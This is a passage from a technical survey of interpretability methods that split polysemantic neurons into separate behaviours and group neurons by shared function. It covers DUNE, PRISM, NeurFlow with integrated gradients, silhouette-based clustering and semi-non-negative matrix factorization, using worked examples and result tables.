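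Bağcı and colleagues compared these methods on the last layer of DINOv2, with about eight units for every original neuron in most cases. They used three measures of whether a unit responds to one thing:

- The coherence score takes the 100 images that most activate a unit and averages the cosine similarity between their activation vectors, with more weight on stronger activations.
- The simulation score finds the single concept that best explains a unit and measures the correlation between the activations it predicts for new images and the real ones. Unlike the other two measures, it covers weak activations.
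- For the win rate, three models that process both images and text look at the top nine images for two units from different methods and vote on which set is more coherent.

Two more measures concern faithfulness. *R*² is the share of the variation in the original activations that a method reproduces, and accuracy is how often a classifier is right when it uses the reproduced activations. All figures are percentages.

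| Method | Coherence | Simulation | Win rate | Accuracy | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27.3 | 84.3 | 99.97 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 33.7 | 79.7 | 82.2 |
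| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 100 |

DUNE has the best coherence and simulation scores and loses no accuracy, although its lead in simulation over the Archetypal autoencoder is small. The three judges preferred Semi-NMF, which represents activation vectors as non-negative combinations of learned directions, but it reproduces little more than half of the variation. The JumpReLU autoencoder is almost perfectly faithful, but its units are less coherent than the neurons they replace.

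DUNE's advantage is less consistent in other networks. In a larger version of DINOv2, it still had the highest coherence, but its simulation score was 30.2, below the Archetypal autoencoder's 37.2. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE's simulation score was 18.5, barely above the original neurons' 18.2 and well below the Matching Pursuit autoencoder's 33.0.

These experiments don't settle whether contribution vectors are better than activation vectors. When Bağcı and colleagues clustered activation vectors and used the cluster centres as directions, coherence rose to 80.1 and simulation fell to 25.7. The high coherence is expected, since the score measures similarity between the same activation vectors that formed the clusters. This variant also doesn't split the neuron's weights, so simulation could have fallen for that reason or because of the switch to activation vectors.

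The results for language models are mixed. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, DUNE had the highest simulation score, 8.3 against 7.0 for the best autoencoder, though both are low. In another test, a language model had to pick the odd one out from five passages, four of which activated the unit. It succeeded 20.8% of the time for DUNE's subunits and 20.3% for the original neurons, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The best transcoder reached 32.3%. When only activations above 75% of each unit's maximum counted, DUNE's score on this test rose to 38.3%, close to the 42.6% of one of the strongest autoencoders. The subunits' strongest responses therefore seem fairly coherent, and much more so than their weak ones.

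Explicit subunits also let researchers intervene on one behaviour. Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from an image-captioning model's captions by setting the subunits that favoured it to zero. In their best setting, the object disappeared from 69% of captions, and 56% of the other objects stayed. Setting whole neurons to zero removed the object from only 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other objects. Multiplying the two rates gives 39% for DUNE. The best product for any autoencoder was 32%, which required pushing activations below zero.

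DUNE treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons can represent the same thing. Bağcı and colleagues list this redundancy as a limitation, but one would also hope to find it if several neurons share a function.

### Clustering text: PRISM and NeuronScope

For language models, another option is to cluster a neuron's activating texts by meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 passages for each neuron and converts them into vectors with a separate sentence-embedding model. It then sorts the passages into five clusters with k-means and has a large language model describe the 20 passages in each cluster that activate the neuron most strongly. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

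PRISM checks a description by comparing the neuron's activations on texts generated to match the description with its activations on unrelated texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the neuron more than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. The average fell to 0.65 when the descriptions came from other neurons, and to 0.68 when they came from clusters of random sentences.

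These controls show how much having five attempts raises a neuron's score. Averaged over all five descriptions, the real ones scored 0.65 and the controls 0.52 and 0.54. PRISM therefore usually finds at least one description that fits well, but its typical description is only moderately accurate. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also reports that its descriptions are more accurate than those from methods that give each neuron only one, but the best of five descriptions has an advantage over a single attempt.

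*NeuronScope* (2026) breaks the texts that activate a neuron into smaller segments of meaning and then clusters the segments. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the segments for neuron 2941 formed several well-separated clusters, each containing segments with similar meanings or structures. Several language-model agents then write explanations and revise them against the neuron's real activations.

Clusters based on meaning are easy to describe but may not match differences in what activates the neuron. A neuron that fires on the word "a" in any context could have passages about cooking, football and law among its top examples. A sentence-embedding model would separate these passages by topic, although the neuron responds to the same word in all of them. Foote gives this kind of risk as a reason for using the model's own weights and representations. The feedback in NeuronScope and the scoring in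 PRISM can show that a description fits the neuron badly, but neither directly tests whether two clusters are two separate behaviours. PRISM partly allows for the problem by comparing the five descriptions and treating the neuron as having one meaning if they are very similar.

### How many behaviours to look for

PRISM and PURE fix the number of clusters in advance, so they split a neuron that has one behaviour and merge some of the behaviours of a neuron that has ten. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also uses five clusters, because using more mostly repeated the same labels across several clusters, and the explanations scored lower on average.

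In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticise using a fixed number of behaviours as a manual heuristic, and instead determine the number automatically for each neuron. Their method also avoids architecture-specific rules, so they can use it to compare polysemanticity between convolutional networks and transformers, and between early and late layers.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) is more specific about how to choose. It crops a neuron's top images to the relevant patches, clusters them, and picks the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. If *d* is a patch's mean distance to the others in its own cluster and *e* its mean distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

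(*e* − *d*) / max(*d*, *e*).

A patch with *d* = 2 and *e* = 8 scores 0.75, while one halfway between two clusters scores 0. The score for a given number of clusters is the average over all patches. The silhouette isn't defined when there is only one cluster, so this rule can't by itself show that a neuron has a single behaviour.

HDBSCAN can give that result, and DUNE leaves such neurons unsplit. But HDBSCAN needs a minimum cluster size, and the number of clusters it finds depends heavily on this setting and on the number of inputs. With the 60,000 strongest inputs per neuron and a minimum size of 1,000, Bağcı and colleagues got about four subunits per neuron in DINOv2. With 400,000 inputs they got eight, and lowering the minimum size to 750 raised this to 11.4. They adjusted these settings to match the size of the autoencoders in each comparison. Three neurons in Gemma for which they publish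 examples have 19, 24 and 24 subunits, but these are not reliable counts of the neurons' behaviours. Even when a method sets the number of clusters automatically, someone still has to decide how different two inputs must be to count as two behaviours.

### Which inputs to collect

Clustering can only find behaviours that are present in the collected inputs. These are usually the 100 inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, so they can miss a behaviour that is rare or that involves weaker activations than another.

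Foote gives an example of the first. In one GPT-2 neuron, texts for the main behaviour outnumber those for a second by almost 50 to 1. If we drew 100 texts at random from this mixture, we would expect about two examples of the rarer behaviour and would have a 14% chance of seeing none. If we also discarded clusters with fewer than five members, as O'Mahony and colleagues did, we would lose the rarer behaviour about 95% of the time. Collecting more inputs helps, as long as the minimum cluster size doesn't grow in proportion.

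Using more inputs helps less with the second problem if they are all the neuron's strongest ones. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 8 and 10 for cars and between 3 and 5 for cats. If the dataset has 1,000 cars, the top 1,000 inputs contain no cats. Foote tried to reduce this bias by taking the first 100 texts that reached 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, whether or not they were the strongest. That would still miss the cats in this example, because the cutoff would be 7.5.

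PRISM samples 1,000 passages spread evenly over the top 1% of activations, which also covers a wider range than the top few hundred but leaves out the other 99%. It ranks 512-token passages by mean activation, which can favour weak, sustained activation over a brief, strong one. A passage where the neuron's activation is 10 on one token and 0 on the rest has a mean of about 0.02, so it ranks below a passage where the activation is 0.1 throughout. DUNE's selection for DINOv2 reaches much further down, taking 400,000 of about 2.6 million inputs, or roughly the top 15%.

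We can also cover the whole activation range deliberately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* uses k-means to divide the activation values into five ranges and looks for an explanation of each. In the example above, this could put cats and cars in different ranges. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that different concepts occupy different activation ranges. When the ranges overlap, activation strength alone can't separate the behaviours, so we still need to compare the inputs within each range.

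Weak activations may be worth ignoring, though, because they may be only interference from superposition. The language-model results for DUNE are consistent with this, since its subunits looked much more coherent when only strong activations counted. But a cutoff high enough to remove interference can also remove a real but weak behaviour. A reasonable compromise is to sample several activation ranges separately and cluster the contribution vectors in each. If cats activate the neuron at 4 and consistently do so through the same earlier neurons, their vectors will form a dense cluster even though 4 is far below the neuron's strongest activations, whereas interference from many unrelated features should be more scattered.

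## Grouping neurons through the behaviours they share

After separating each neuron's behaviours, researchers can match behaviours instead of whole neurons. P can then be grouped with Q because both respond to cats, and with R because both respond to cars. NeurFlow, which Cao and colleagues developed for image classifiers, works this way. It explains one class at a time, such as "bee", starting from the output neuron for that class. It selects the neurons in the previous layer that influence the output neuron most and sorts them into groups. It then repeats the process for each selected neuron, working back through the layers.

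### Selecting neurons with integrated gradients

Cao and colleagues take the photos that the network assigns to the class and cut them into overlapping patches of three sizes: the whole photo, and crops with half or a quarter of its width and height. Each photo gives 1 + 9 + 49 = 59 patches, so the total of about 2,500 patches comes from only about 40 photos. They use the 50 patches that activate a neuron most strongly to represent everything it responds to.

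NeurFlow analyses one class at a time, which limits the behaviours it can find. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cats and cars, but it would look like a pure cat detector in an analysis of "tabby cat" unless some of the photos also contained cars. The groups are therefore specific to a class, and a neuron can be grouped with different neurons for different classes.

For each target neuron, NeurFlow is meant to find up to 16 earlier neurons whose removal would replace as many of the target's top 50 patches as possible. A layer of 500 neurons has about 6 × 10²⁹ sets of 16, too many to try, so Cao and colleagues score each earlier neuron separately and keep the 16 with the largest absolute scores. These can include neurons that lower the target's activation as well as neurons that raise it.

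The score is based on integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced to divide a network's output among its inputs. The simplest method, multiplying each input by the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with that input), can fail when the output has levelled off. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so this method would give *x* no credit for an output that it entirely determines.

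Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*. Input *i* gets

(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct credit of 1. The credits for all inputs always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

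For a single ReLU neuron, the result is closely related to the contribution vector. P's contributions for a cat were 6 from whiskers and 2 from rounded edges. If P had a bias of −4, its activation would be 4, and it would be active only on the second half of a path from zero. Each contribution would therefore be halved, to 3 and 1, which add up to 4. NeurFlow uses a baseline of zero, approximates the integral with 50 steps, and adds the results over all positions and all 50 patches. It needs only gradients, so it also works when several convolutions lie between the two layers, whereas weights can be compared directly only between consecutive layers.

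*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a zero baseline, an input near zero gets almost no credit, because the formula multiplies by the input. NeurFlow can therefore miss neurons that matter because they are inactive. Suppose a target neuron computes ReLU(wheels − fur). Car patches have 5 for wheels and 0 for fur, while round cat faces have 9 for wheels and 8 for fur. The target's activation is 5 for cars and 1 for cats, so its top patches are all cars, and the fur neuron's score on them is zero. If we removed the fur neuron, the target's activation for cats would rise to 9, and cat patches would replace the car patches in its top 50. The fur neuron is therefore essential by NeurFlow's own definition, even though its score is zero.

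Integrated gradients can also miss a neuron that matters only in combination with another. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁, whereas Shapley values, which HINT uses, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but it affects grouping because the argument for groups is that a later neuron may need several earlier neurons to be active together. If a target took the minimum of A and B, the more active neuron would get no credit and might never reach the grouping stage.

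The scores nevertheless seem to work reasonably well. When Cao and colleagues removed single neurons, the size of a neuron's score and the change in the target's top patches had a correlation above 0.6 in every layer they tested. Removing the highest-scoring neurons, rather than the 16 with the largest weights to the target, replaced about four more of the top 50 patches in ResNet50, but less than one more in GoogLeNet.

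Cao and colleagues also tried between 30 and 190 top patches instead of 50. On average, at least 14 of the 16 selected neurons stayed the same, so the researchers conclude that the results don't depend on the number of patches. But they compared only which neurons NeurFlow selects. A longer list of patches could still reveal a rarer behaviour and change the groups.

### From patches to groups

NeurFlow next splits each selected neuron's 50 patches into behaviours. It represents each patch as a vector containing the mean of every feature map in a layer, then uses agglomerative clustering to group patches with similar vectors. The mean vector of each cluster represents one behaviour.

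A second round of agglomerative clustering compares these averages across all the selected neurons. Neurons with behaviours in the same cluster form a group. For "bee" in a late layer of ResNet50, the groups represent pink petals, green backgrounds and bees.

The two rounds seem to use different layers. In the published notation, the vectors that split a neuron's patches come from the layer before it, while the averages come from the neuron's own layer. The first round is therefore similar to clustering contribution vectors, but without the weights. Two patches showing cats can still be separated because only one contains grass, if an earlier neuron responds to grass, even when the neuron of interest is unaffected by that earlier neuron.

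The average describes how the whole layer responds to a set of patches, and is not a mean of the grouped neurons. The neuron whose behaviour it represents is only one of its entries, and mainly serves to choose the patches. Two cat detectors with no top patches in common can still have similar vectors, because the rest of the layer responds to all their patches as cats. This is an advantage over counting shared top images. The disadvantage is that two neurons with the same top patches have exactly the same vector, even if they respond to different parts of the patch. Car and road detectors can therefore be confused again, although small crops reduce this problem because some show only the tarmac.

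#### How the silhouette splits a neuron

NeurFlow chooses the number of behaviours that gives the highest average silhouette score. This score, which Rousseeuw (1987) introduced in *Silhouettes*, compares each patch's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the patch is closer to another cluster than to its own. A patch alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention.

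Because the silhouette score isn't defined for a single cluster, NeurFlow splits every neuron, even Q, which responds only to cats. Q's patches might be split into one behaviour for faces and another for legs. This does little harm if both later join the same cat cluster, but one of them could instead be grouped with an unrelated behaviour of another neuron.

Outliers make this more likely. Rousseeuw gives an example with seven identical objects and one far away. Separating the eighth object gives an average silhouette of 7/8, or about 0.88, although most people would see one cluster and an exception. With 49 very similar cat patches and one strange patch, the average would be close to 0.98, so NeurFlow would treat the strange patch as a separate behaviour. The published algorithm has no minimum cluster size, and the second round of clustering gives this behaviour the same weight as the one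 with 49 patches. A rule like O'Mahony and colleagues' minimum of five images would remove it, but could also discard a rare behaviour.

### P, Q and R again

Suppose we apply these steps to P, Q and R using patches of both cats and cars, and correctly find two behaviours for P and one each for Q and R. The table shows the four average vectors for a layer that contains only these three neurons.

| Behaviour | Entry for P | Entry for Q | Entry for R |
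|---|---|---|---|
| P on cats | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q on cats | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P on cars | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R on cars | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two cat vectors are identical, as are the two car vectors, and each cat vector is a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from each car vector. Clustering the four vectors gives one cluster with the cat behaviours of P and Q, and another with the car behaviours of P and R. P is in both groups and Q and R are in separate groups, which no correlation threshold could achieve with whole neurons.

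#### Why membership should not be transitive

This result depends on how we turn clusters of behaviours into groups of neurons. Cao and colleagues write that two neurons are "clustered together if there exists" a behaviour of each in the same cluster. Under this rule, P belongs with Q and also with R. If we also assume that belonging together is transitive, Q and R must be in the same group as well. The pure cat detector and the pure car detector are then grouped together again, even though we separated P's behaviours.

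The problem gets worse with more neurons, since each one with two behaviours can connect two groups. Suppose each of 16 neurons has two behaviours, which fall at random into two of eight clusters. If no cluster is empty, transitive merging puts all 16 neurons in a single group more than 99% of the time. Real behaviours don't fall at random, but NeurFlow gives every neuron at least two, so many accidental connections would be possible.

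The rest of the paper supports overlapping groups. Cao and colleagues define a group as the neurons with behaviours in one cluster, and the group's concept as the union of only the patches in that cluster. The cat group's concept therefore includes P's cat patches but not its car patches. These definitions allow P to appear in a second group. The sentence about neurons being "clustered together" is best read as a statement about pairs of neurons, and code that implements the method should produce one group per cluster of behaviours.

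Overlap creates a different problem when NeurFlow connects groups in successive layers. It adds up the influence of each neuron in the earlier group on the behaviours in the later one, but doesn't record which of the earlier neuron's behaviours was responsible. Suppose a later cat neuron gets half of its input from P, half from Q and none from R. The cat group then has a total influence of 1 and the car group has 0.5, all of it from P, so the car group seems to help detect cats. One solution would be to count P's influence only in the group whose vector is closest to the layer's response to the later neuron's patches.

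### Linkage, thresholds and the number of clusters

P, Q and R are easy to group because their behaviours match exactly. When behaviours match only partly, the grouping depends on the linkage rule, which defines the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, complete linkage uses the furthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. Ward's method makes the merge that least increases the total squared distance between members and their cluster's mean.

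Suppose four behaviours lie on a line, with tabby cats at 0, lynxes at 2, foxes at 4.1 and dogs at 6.3, and we stop merging at a distance of 2.5. Single linkage puts all four in one cluster because the largest gap between neighbours is only 2.2. This is another kind of transitive merging, and it can happen even if neurons can belong to several groups. Complete and average linkage both stop at two clusters, one with tabbies and lynxes and the other with foxes and dogs. These clusters are more compact, but the boundary is hard to justify because foxes are closer to lynxes than to dogs.

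Cao and colleagues don't state which linkage rule they use for the second round or how they decide when to stop. For agglomerative clustering, they cite a paper about Ward's method, which suggests but doesn't establish that they used it. Someone who reimplemented NeurFlow from their description could therefore get different groups from the same neurons.

Stopping at a fixed distance lets the number of groups vary, but the distance has to suit the layer. The rescaling described earlier, which doubles activations and halves outgoing weights without affecting the output, would double all the distances between behaviours. A threshold that used to produce two groups might then produce ten. Doubling only one neuron's activations would make differences in that neuron count for more. Dividing each neuron's activations by their maximum would remove this dependence on scale, but it would also make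 a neuron that barely responds to anything count as much as the others.

Fixing the number of groups avoids choosing a distance, but it forces the behaviours into that number of groups whether or not they suit it. Dividing the four behaviours of P, Q and R into three groups would arbitrarily separate two identical vectors, while using one group would merge cats and cars.

Researchers can make these choices without noticing if they keep a library's default settings. NeuroX, a library for analysing neurons, clusters them by the correlation of their activations, and its defaults are average linkage and a threshold of 0.5. It also ignores the sign of the correlation by default, so two neurons that respond to opposite inputs can end up in the same cluster. That may be useful for finding redundant information, but such neurons hardly share a function in the sense of responding to the same thing.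 Repeating the grouping with another linkage rule and a slightly different threshold is a simple way to check whether the groups depend on these settings. P and Q's cat behaviours stay together under any reasonable choice, but the fox's group changes.

### Leaving some neurons ungrouped

Some neurons may have no counterpart among the neurons we compare. This can happen in NeurFlow because it compares only the neurons selected for a target. If Q were not selected, P's cat behaviour would have no counterpart, even though the layer contains one. A threshold can leave such a neuron in a group of its own, whereas a fixed number of clusters may force it into the nearest group.

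HDBSCAN can leave more points ungrouped, since it assigns those in sparse regions to no cluster. In an informal experiment, researchers compared the learned directions, or features, of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, and HDBSCAN left more than 90% of the features unclustered in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 Small, it clustered at most about 35% of features, and reached that level in only one layer.

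The clusters it did find were often easy to interpret. One contained 17 features for compass directions, including separate features for "northern", "southern" and "Western". Another contained features for different days of the week and for "yesterday". A third grouped features for different senses of the word "side", which shows that a tight cluster can reflect a shared word rather than a shared meaning.

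The experiment does not show that 90% of neurons have no partner. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate meanings that neurons mix, so their features should need less grouping than neurons do. At least some runs also used a minimum cluster size of three, which would exclude groups of two, such as P and Q. Even a point in a sparse region can have a clear nearest neighbour. The researchers also tried k-means and agglomerative clustering, with mixed results, and suggested using nearest neighbours to place some of the remaining features.

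Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to force every neuron into a group. A method that assigned every feature to a cluster would have listed the compass directions in the same way as thousands of features with no close neighbours, and readers couldn't have told the two apart. It seems better to report isolated behaviours separately, each with the distance to its nearest neighbour.

### Discrete groups or a continuum

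The foxes and lynxes raise a more basic doubt about whether there are separate groups to find. Rousseeuw warns that methods for dividing data into *k* clusters "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like". The silhouette doesn't fully protect against this. If points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, and cutting it into three equal parts gives 0.59. Choosing the higher score would mean reporting two clusters in data with no gap anywhere. Both scores are also above 0.5, which is a common threshold for reasonable evidence of clusters.

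Neuroscientists face the same question about biological neurons. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained artificial networks to predict how neurons in animals respond to images or films. Each biological neuron had its own list of weights in the model, which served as its signature. They added a term to the training objective that pulled these signatures towards a chosen number of cluster centres. If the neurons came in distinct types, this should make the clusters more consistent without worsening the predictions.

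They measured consistency by training the model from three different starting points and comparing the resulting clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two clusterings agree about whether a pair of neurons belongs together. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the marmoset retina, where biologists have already established distinct cell types, the index reached 0.96. The clusters matched the known types almost perfectly, even though one type had only five cells and another had 78. The method can therefore find discrete types when they exist.

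The results were different for the visual cortex of mice. Nellen and colleagues tried every multiple of five from 5 to 60 clusters. The extra term roughly doubled the index. If there were a true number of types, the index should peak at that number, but it had no clear peak. Strengthening the term further made the clusters look increasingly well separated in plots of the signatures, but it worsened the model's predictions and didn't make the clusters more consistent. The training had apparently created the separation by removing real differences between neurons. Nellen and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably form a functional continuum with some local structure.

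This is not direct evidence about artificial networks, where the answer may differ between layers, as it does between the retina and the cortex. Discrete behaviours can also look like a continuum when we compare whole neurons. P's signature lies between those of Q and R because P responds to both cats and cars. Many such neurons, responding to cats and cars in different proportions, would fill the space between the two pure detectors, even though each individual response was to either a cat or a car. The behaviours could therefore form clusters even if the whole neurons don't.

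Some behaviours seem to vary by degrees, though. GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors are one example, and the underwater scenes that O'Mahony and colleagues could split or keep together by changing the threshold are another. A group called "floppy ears" can still be a convenient summary, but the number of such groups in a layer would depend more on the threshold than on the network.

We can test this for a particular network by adapting Nellen and colleagues' approach. The network's weights are fixed, so instead of retraining it we could divide the photos into two halves, form groups separately with each half, and count how often the two groupings agree on whether a pair of neurons belongs together. This would also work with overlapping groups, whereas the adjusted Rand index assumes that each neuron is in exactly one. If agreement is much better than chance and peaks at a particular number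 of groups, that is some evidence that the groups are discrete. If agreement changes little with the number of groups, the boundaries are probably arbitrary, and it makes more sense to record how close each neuron is to several groups than to assign it to one.

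## Letting a neuron belong to several groups with different weights

Clustering behaviours can put a neuron in several groups, but each membership is all or nothing. Matrix factorization gives every neuron a weight in every group, so a neuron can matter a lot to one group and only slightly to another. It also finds all the groups at once, without first separating each neuron's behaviours.

### Factorizing a table by hand

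Let *A* be a table of activations with one row per neuron and one column per input. Factorization looks for two other tables, *Z* and *Y*, whose product is close to it:

*A* ≈ *ZY*.

Each column of *Z* is a group, with one weight per neuron. Each row of *Y* gives the strength of one group in every input. An input's activation vector is therefore roughly a sum of the columns of *Z*, each multiplied by that group's strength in the input.

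Suppose again that P responds to cats and cars, Q only to cats, and R only to cars, but now with activations of different sizes.

| Neuron | Cat | Close-up of a cat | Car | Cat on a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the two photos with only a cat, Q is twice as active as P and R is inactive, so one column of *Z* can be (1, 2, 0). In the photo with only a car, P is twice as active as R, so the other column can be (2, 0, 1). The strengths in *Y* follow from these columns.

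| Group | Weights for P, Q, R | Cat | Close-up of a cat | Car | Cat on a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | (2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

We didn't use the last photo to find the groups, but they reproduce it exactly: 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 3 × (2, 0, 1) = (8, 4, 3). P belongs to both groups, while Q and R each belong to one.

Weights are comparable within a group, but comparing them between groups requires a common scale, such as giving every column of *Z* the same length. P's weights of 1 in the cat group and 2 in the car group don't mean that it matters twice as much to the car group, because we could double the cat group's weights and halve its strengths without changing the product.

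Real activations rarely factorize exactly, so once researchers choose the number of groups, *k*, an algorithm looks for the *Z* and *Y* that minimise the total squared difference between *A* and *ZY*.

### Learned weights and equal-weight means

Clustering is a special case of factorization in which every column of *Y* contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each input then belongs to exactly one group, and the best column of *Z* for a group is the mean activation vector of its inputs. Without this restriction, an input can belong to several groups at different strengths.

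The difference matters when objects appear in the same photo. The mean over the three photos with a cat is about (4.7, 5.3, 1). Because one of the cats was on a car, this mean includes R, which has nothing to do with cats, and makes P nearly as important as Q. The factorization attributes the car's part of the activation to the car group and leaves the cat group at (1, 2, 0).

Averaging over neurons has a similar problem. If we treated P and Q as equal members of a cat group and averaged their activations, the ordinary cat and the car would both score 3. In *Y*, the cat group's strength is 2 for the cat and 0 for the car. The weights alone don't produce the 0, since the car's weighted sum is still 1 × 6 + 2 × 0 = 6. The strength is 0 because the car group already accounts for all of P's activation.

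The main disadvantage of learned weights is that a group's weights depend on which other groups the factorization contains, whereas a mean depends only on its inputs. If the factorization had only one group for the whole table, that group would have to cover both cats and cars.

### Neuron groups for a single image

In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used factorization to reduce a layer of GoogLeNet to a few groups that a person could take in at once. It analysed one image at a time, so the table had a column for each position in the image rather than for each photo. Each group is therefore a weighted set of channels and a map of where they are active in the image. For a photo of a dog and a cat, six groups can stand in for a layer with more than 500 channels.

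The method was non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in *Z* or *Y*. This suits a ReLU network, whose activations are never negative. It also means that groups can only add to one another, not cancel out. The article acknowledges that the constraint makes the groups less efficient at representing the activations, but reports from experience, without measurements, that they seem more independent and more meaningful.

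These groups don't show that neurons share a function in general. The article recomputes them for every image and says that reusing them on another image would not be effective. In a photo of a dog wearing a collar, channels for fur and leather might be grouped together only because they are active at the same positions. Finding groups that hold across inputs requires a table with many inputs.

The article also notes that the table can contain gradients or attributions (estimates of how much each activation contributed to the output) instead of activations. Factorizing gradients would prioritize what could change the network's output, while factorizing attributions would prioritize what caused the current output. Comparing neurons in pairs involves the same choice between upstream and downstream evidence.

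### Groups in language models

In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) extended the approach to language models and to groups that hold across many inputs. The work appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. Each column of their table is an MLP layer's activation vector at one token.

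They kept *Y* non-negative but let *Z* contain negative weights, which is why the method is called semi-non-negative matrix factorization (SNMF). The product of two non-negative tables has no negative entries, but the MLP activations of these models can be negative. GPT-2's activation function gives slightly negative values for some inputs, and Llama and Gemma multiply each activation by a second number that can have either sign. Because *Y* has no negative entries, a group is either absent from a token or present to some degree, and *ZY* still builds each activation vector by adding groups together.

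A negative weight means that the neuron's activation tends to be negative when the group is present. Such a neuron can be an important part of the pattern, but it shares a function with the others in a looser sense than P and Q do, since both of those become more active in response to a cat.

Each group also has a definite effect on the rest of the model. An MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, its outgoing weights, to the residual stream. If *vⱼ* is that vector for neuron *j* and *zⱼ* is the neuron's weight in the group, the group as a whole adds

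*f* = Σ *zⱼvⱼ*

for each unit of strength. This makes it possible to test a group by adding more of *f* and seeing what the model writes.

#### The updates

Shafran and colleagues start from random numbers and alternate between two updates. With *Y* fixed, the best *Z* has a direct formula:

*Z* ← *AY*ᵀ(*YY*ᵀ + *λI*)⁻¹.

This is ordinary least squares, with a small constant *λ* added to keep the inverse numerically stable. When each input belongs to a single group and *λ* is zero, the formula gives the group means above.

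With *Z* fixed, the second update multiplies every entry of *Y* by a positive factor:

*Y* ← *Y* × √{([*Z*ᵀ*A*]₊ + [*Z*ᵀ*Z*]₋*Y*) / ([*Z*ᵀ*A*]₋ + [*Z*ᵀ*Z*]₊*Y*)}.

The outer multiplication, the division and the square root apply to each entry separately. [ ]₊ keeps the positive entries of a table and sets the others to zero, and [ ]₋ does the same for the negative entries, then removes their minus signs. Everything under the root is therefore non-negative, so the entries of *Y* can't change sign.

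For the first cat photo, the activation vector is (2, 4, 0) and the correct strength for the cat group is 2. Suppose the current guess is 1. The top of the fraction is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 and the bottom is (1² + 2²) × 1 = 5, so the guess is multiplied by √2 and becomes 1.41. The next two guesses are 1.68 and 1.83, and later ones approach 2. A strength of exactly 0 would stay at 0, so the starting values of *Y* need to be positive. In the appendix, they are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and *Z* is drawn from a normal distribution. The main text mistakenly swaps these two distributions, which would give *Y* negative starting values.

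#### Sparsity

The method described so far allows a group to give some weight to every neuron in the layer. To prevent this, Shafran and colleagues keep only the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values in each column of *Z* at every step and set the rest to zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so a group contains about 143 of them. For GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 per layer, they keep 5%, or about 154.

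They compared thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10% on Llama and describe 1% as the best on both tests. For steering, 1% did have the highest average in all five layers, but for concept detection, 10% scored higher than 1% in four of the six layers. A group of 143 neurons may therefore be enough to influence the model's output while leaving out neurons that help recognise the concept.

### Detecting a concept

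To produce text for the factorization, Shafran and colleagues took 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features of language models, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They used the tokens from these 200 sentences to form 100, 200, 300 or 400 groups per layer.

They then tested whether a group responds to new examples of its concept. GPT-4o-mini described what the tokens with the highest strengths in *Y* had in common. In one group from the first layer of Llama, for instance, they were forms of the word "resonate". For each description, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the group and five neutral ones. For every sentence, the researchers recorded the highest cosine similarity between the group's column of *Z* and the activation vector of any token. The score is

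log(mean for activating sentences / mean for neutral sentences),

so it is positive if the group matches its own concept better than unrelated text.

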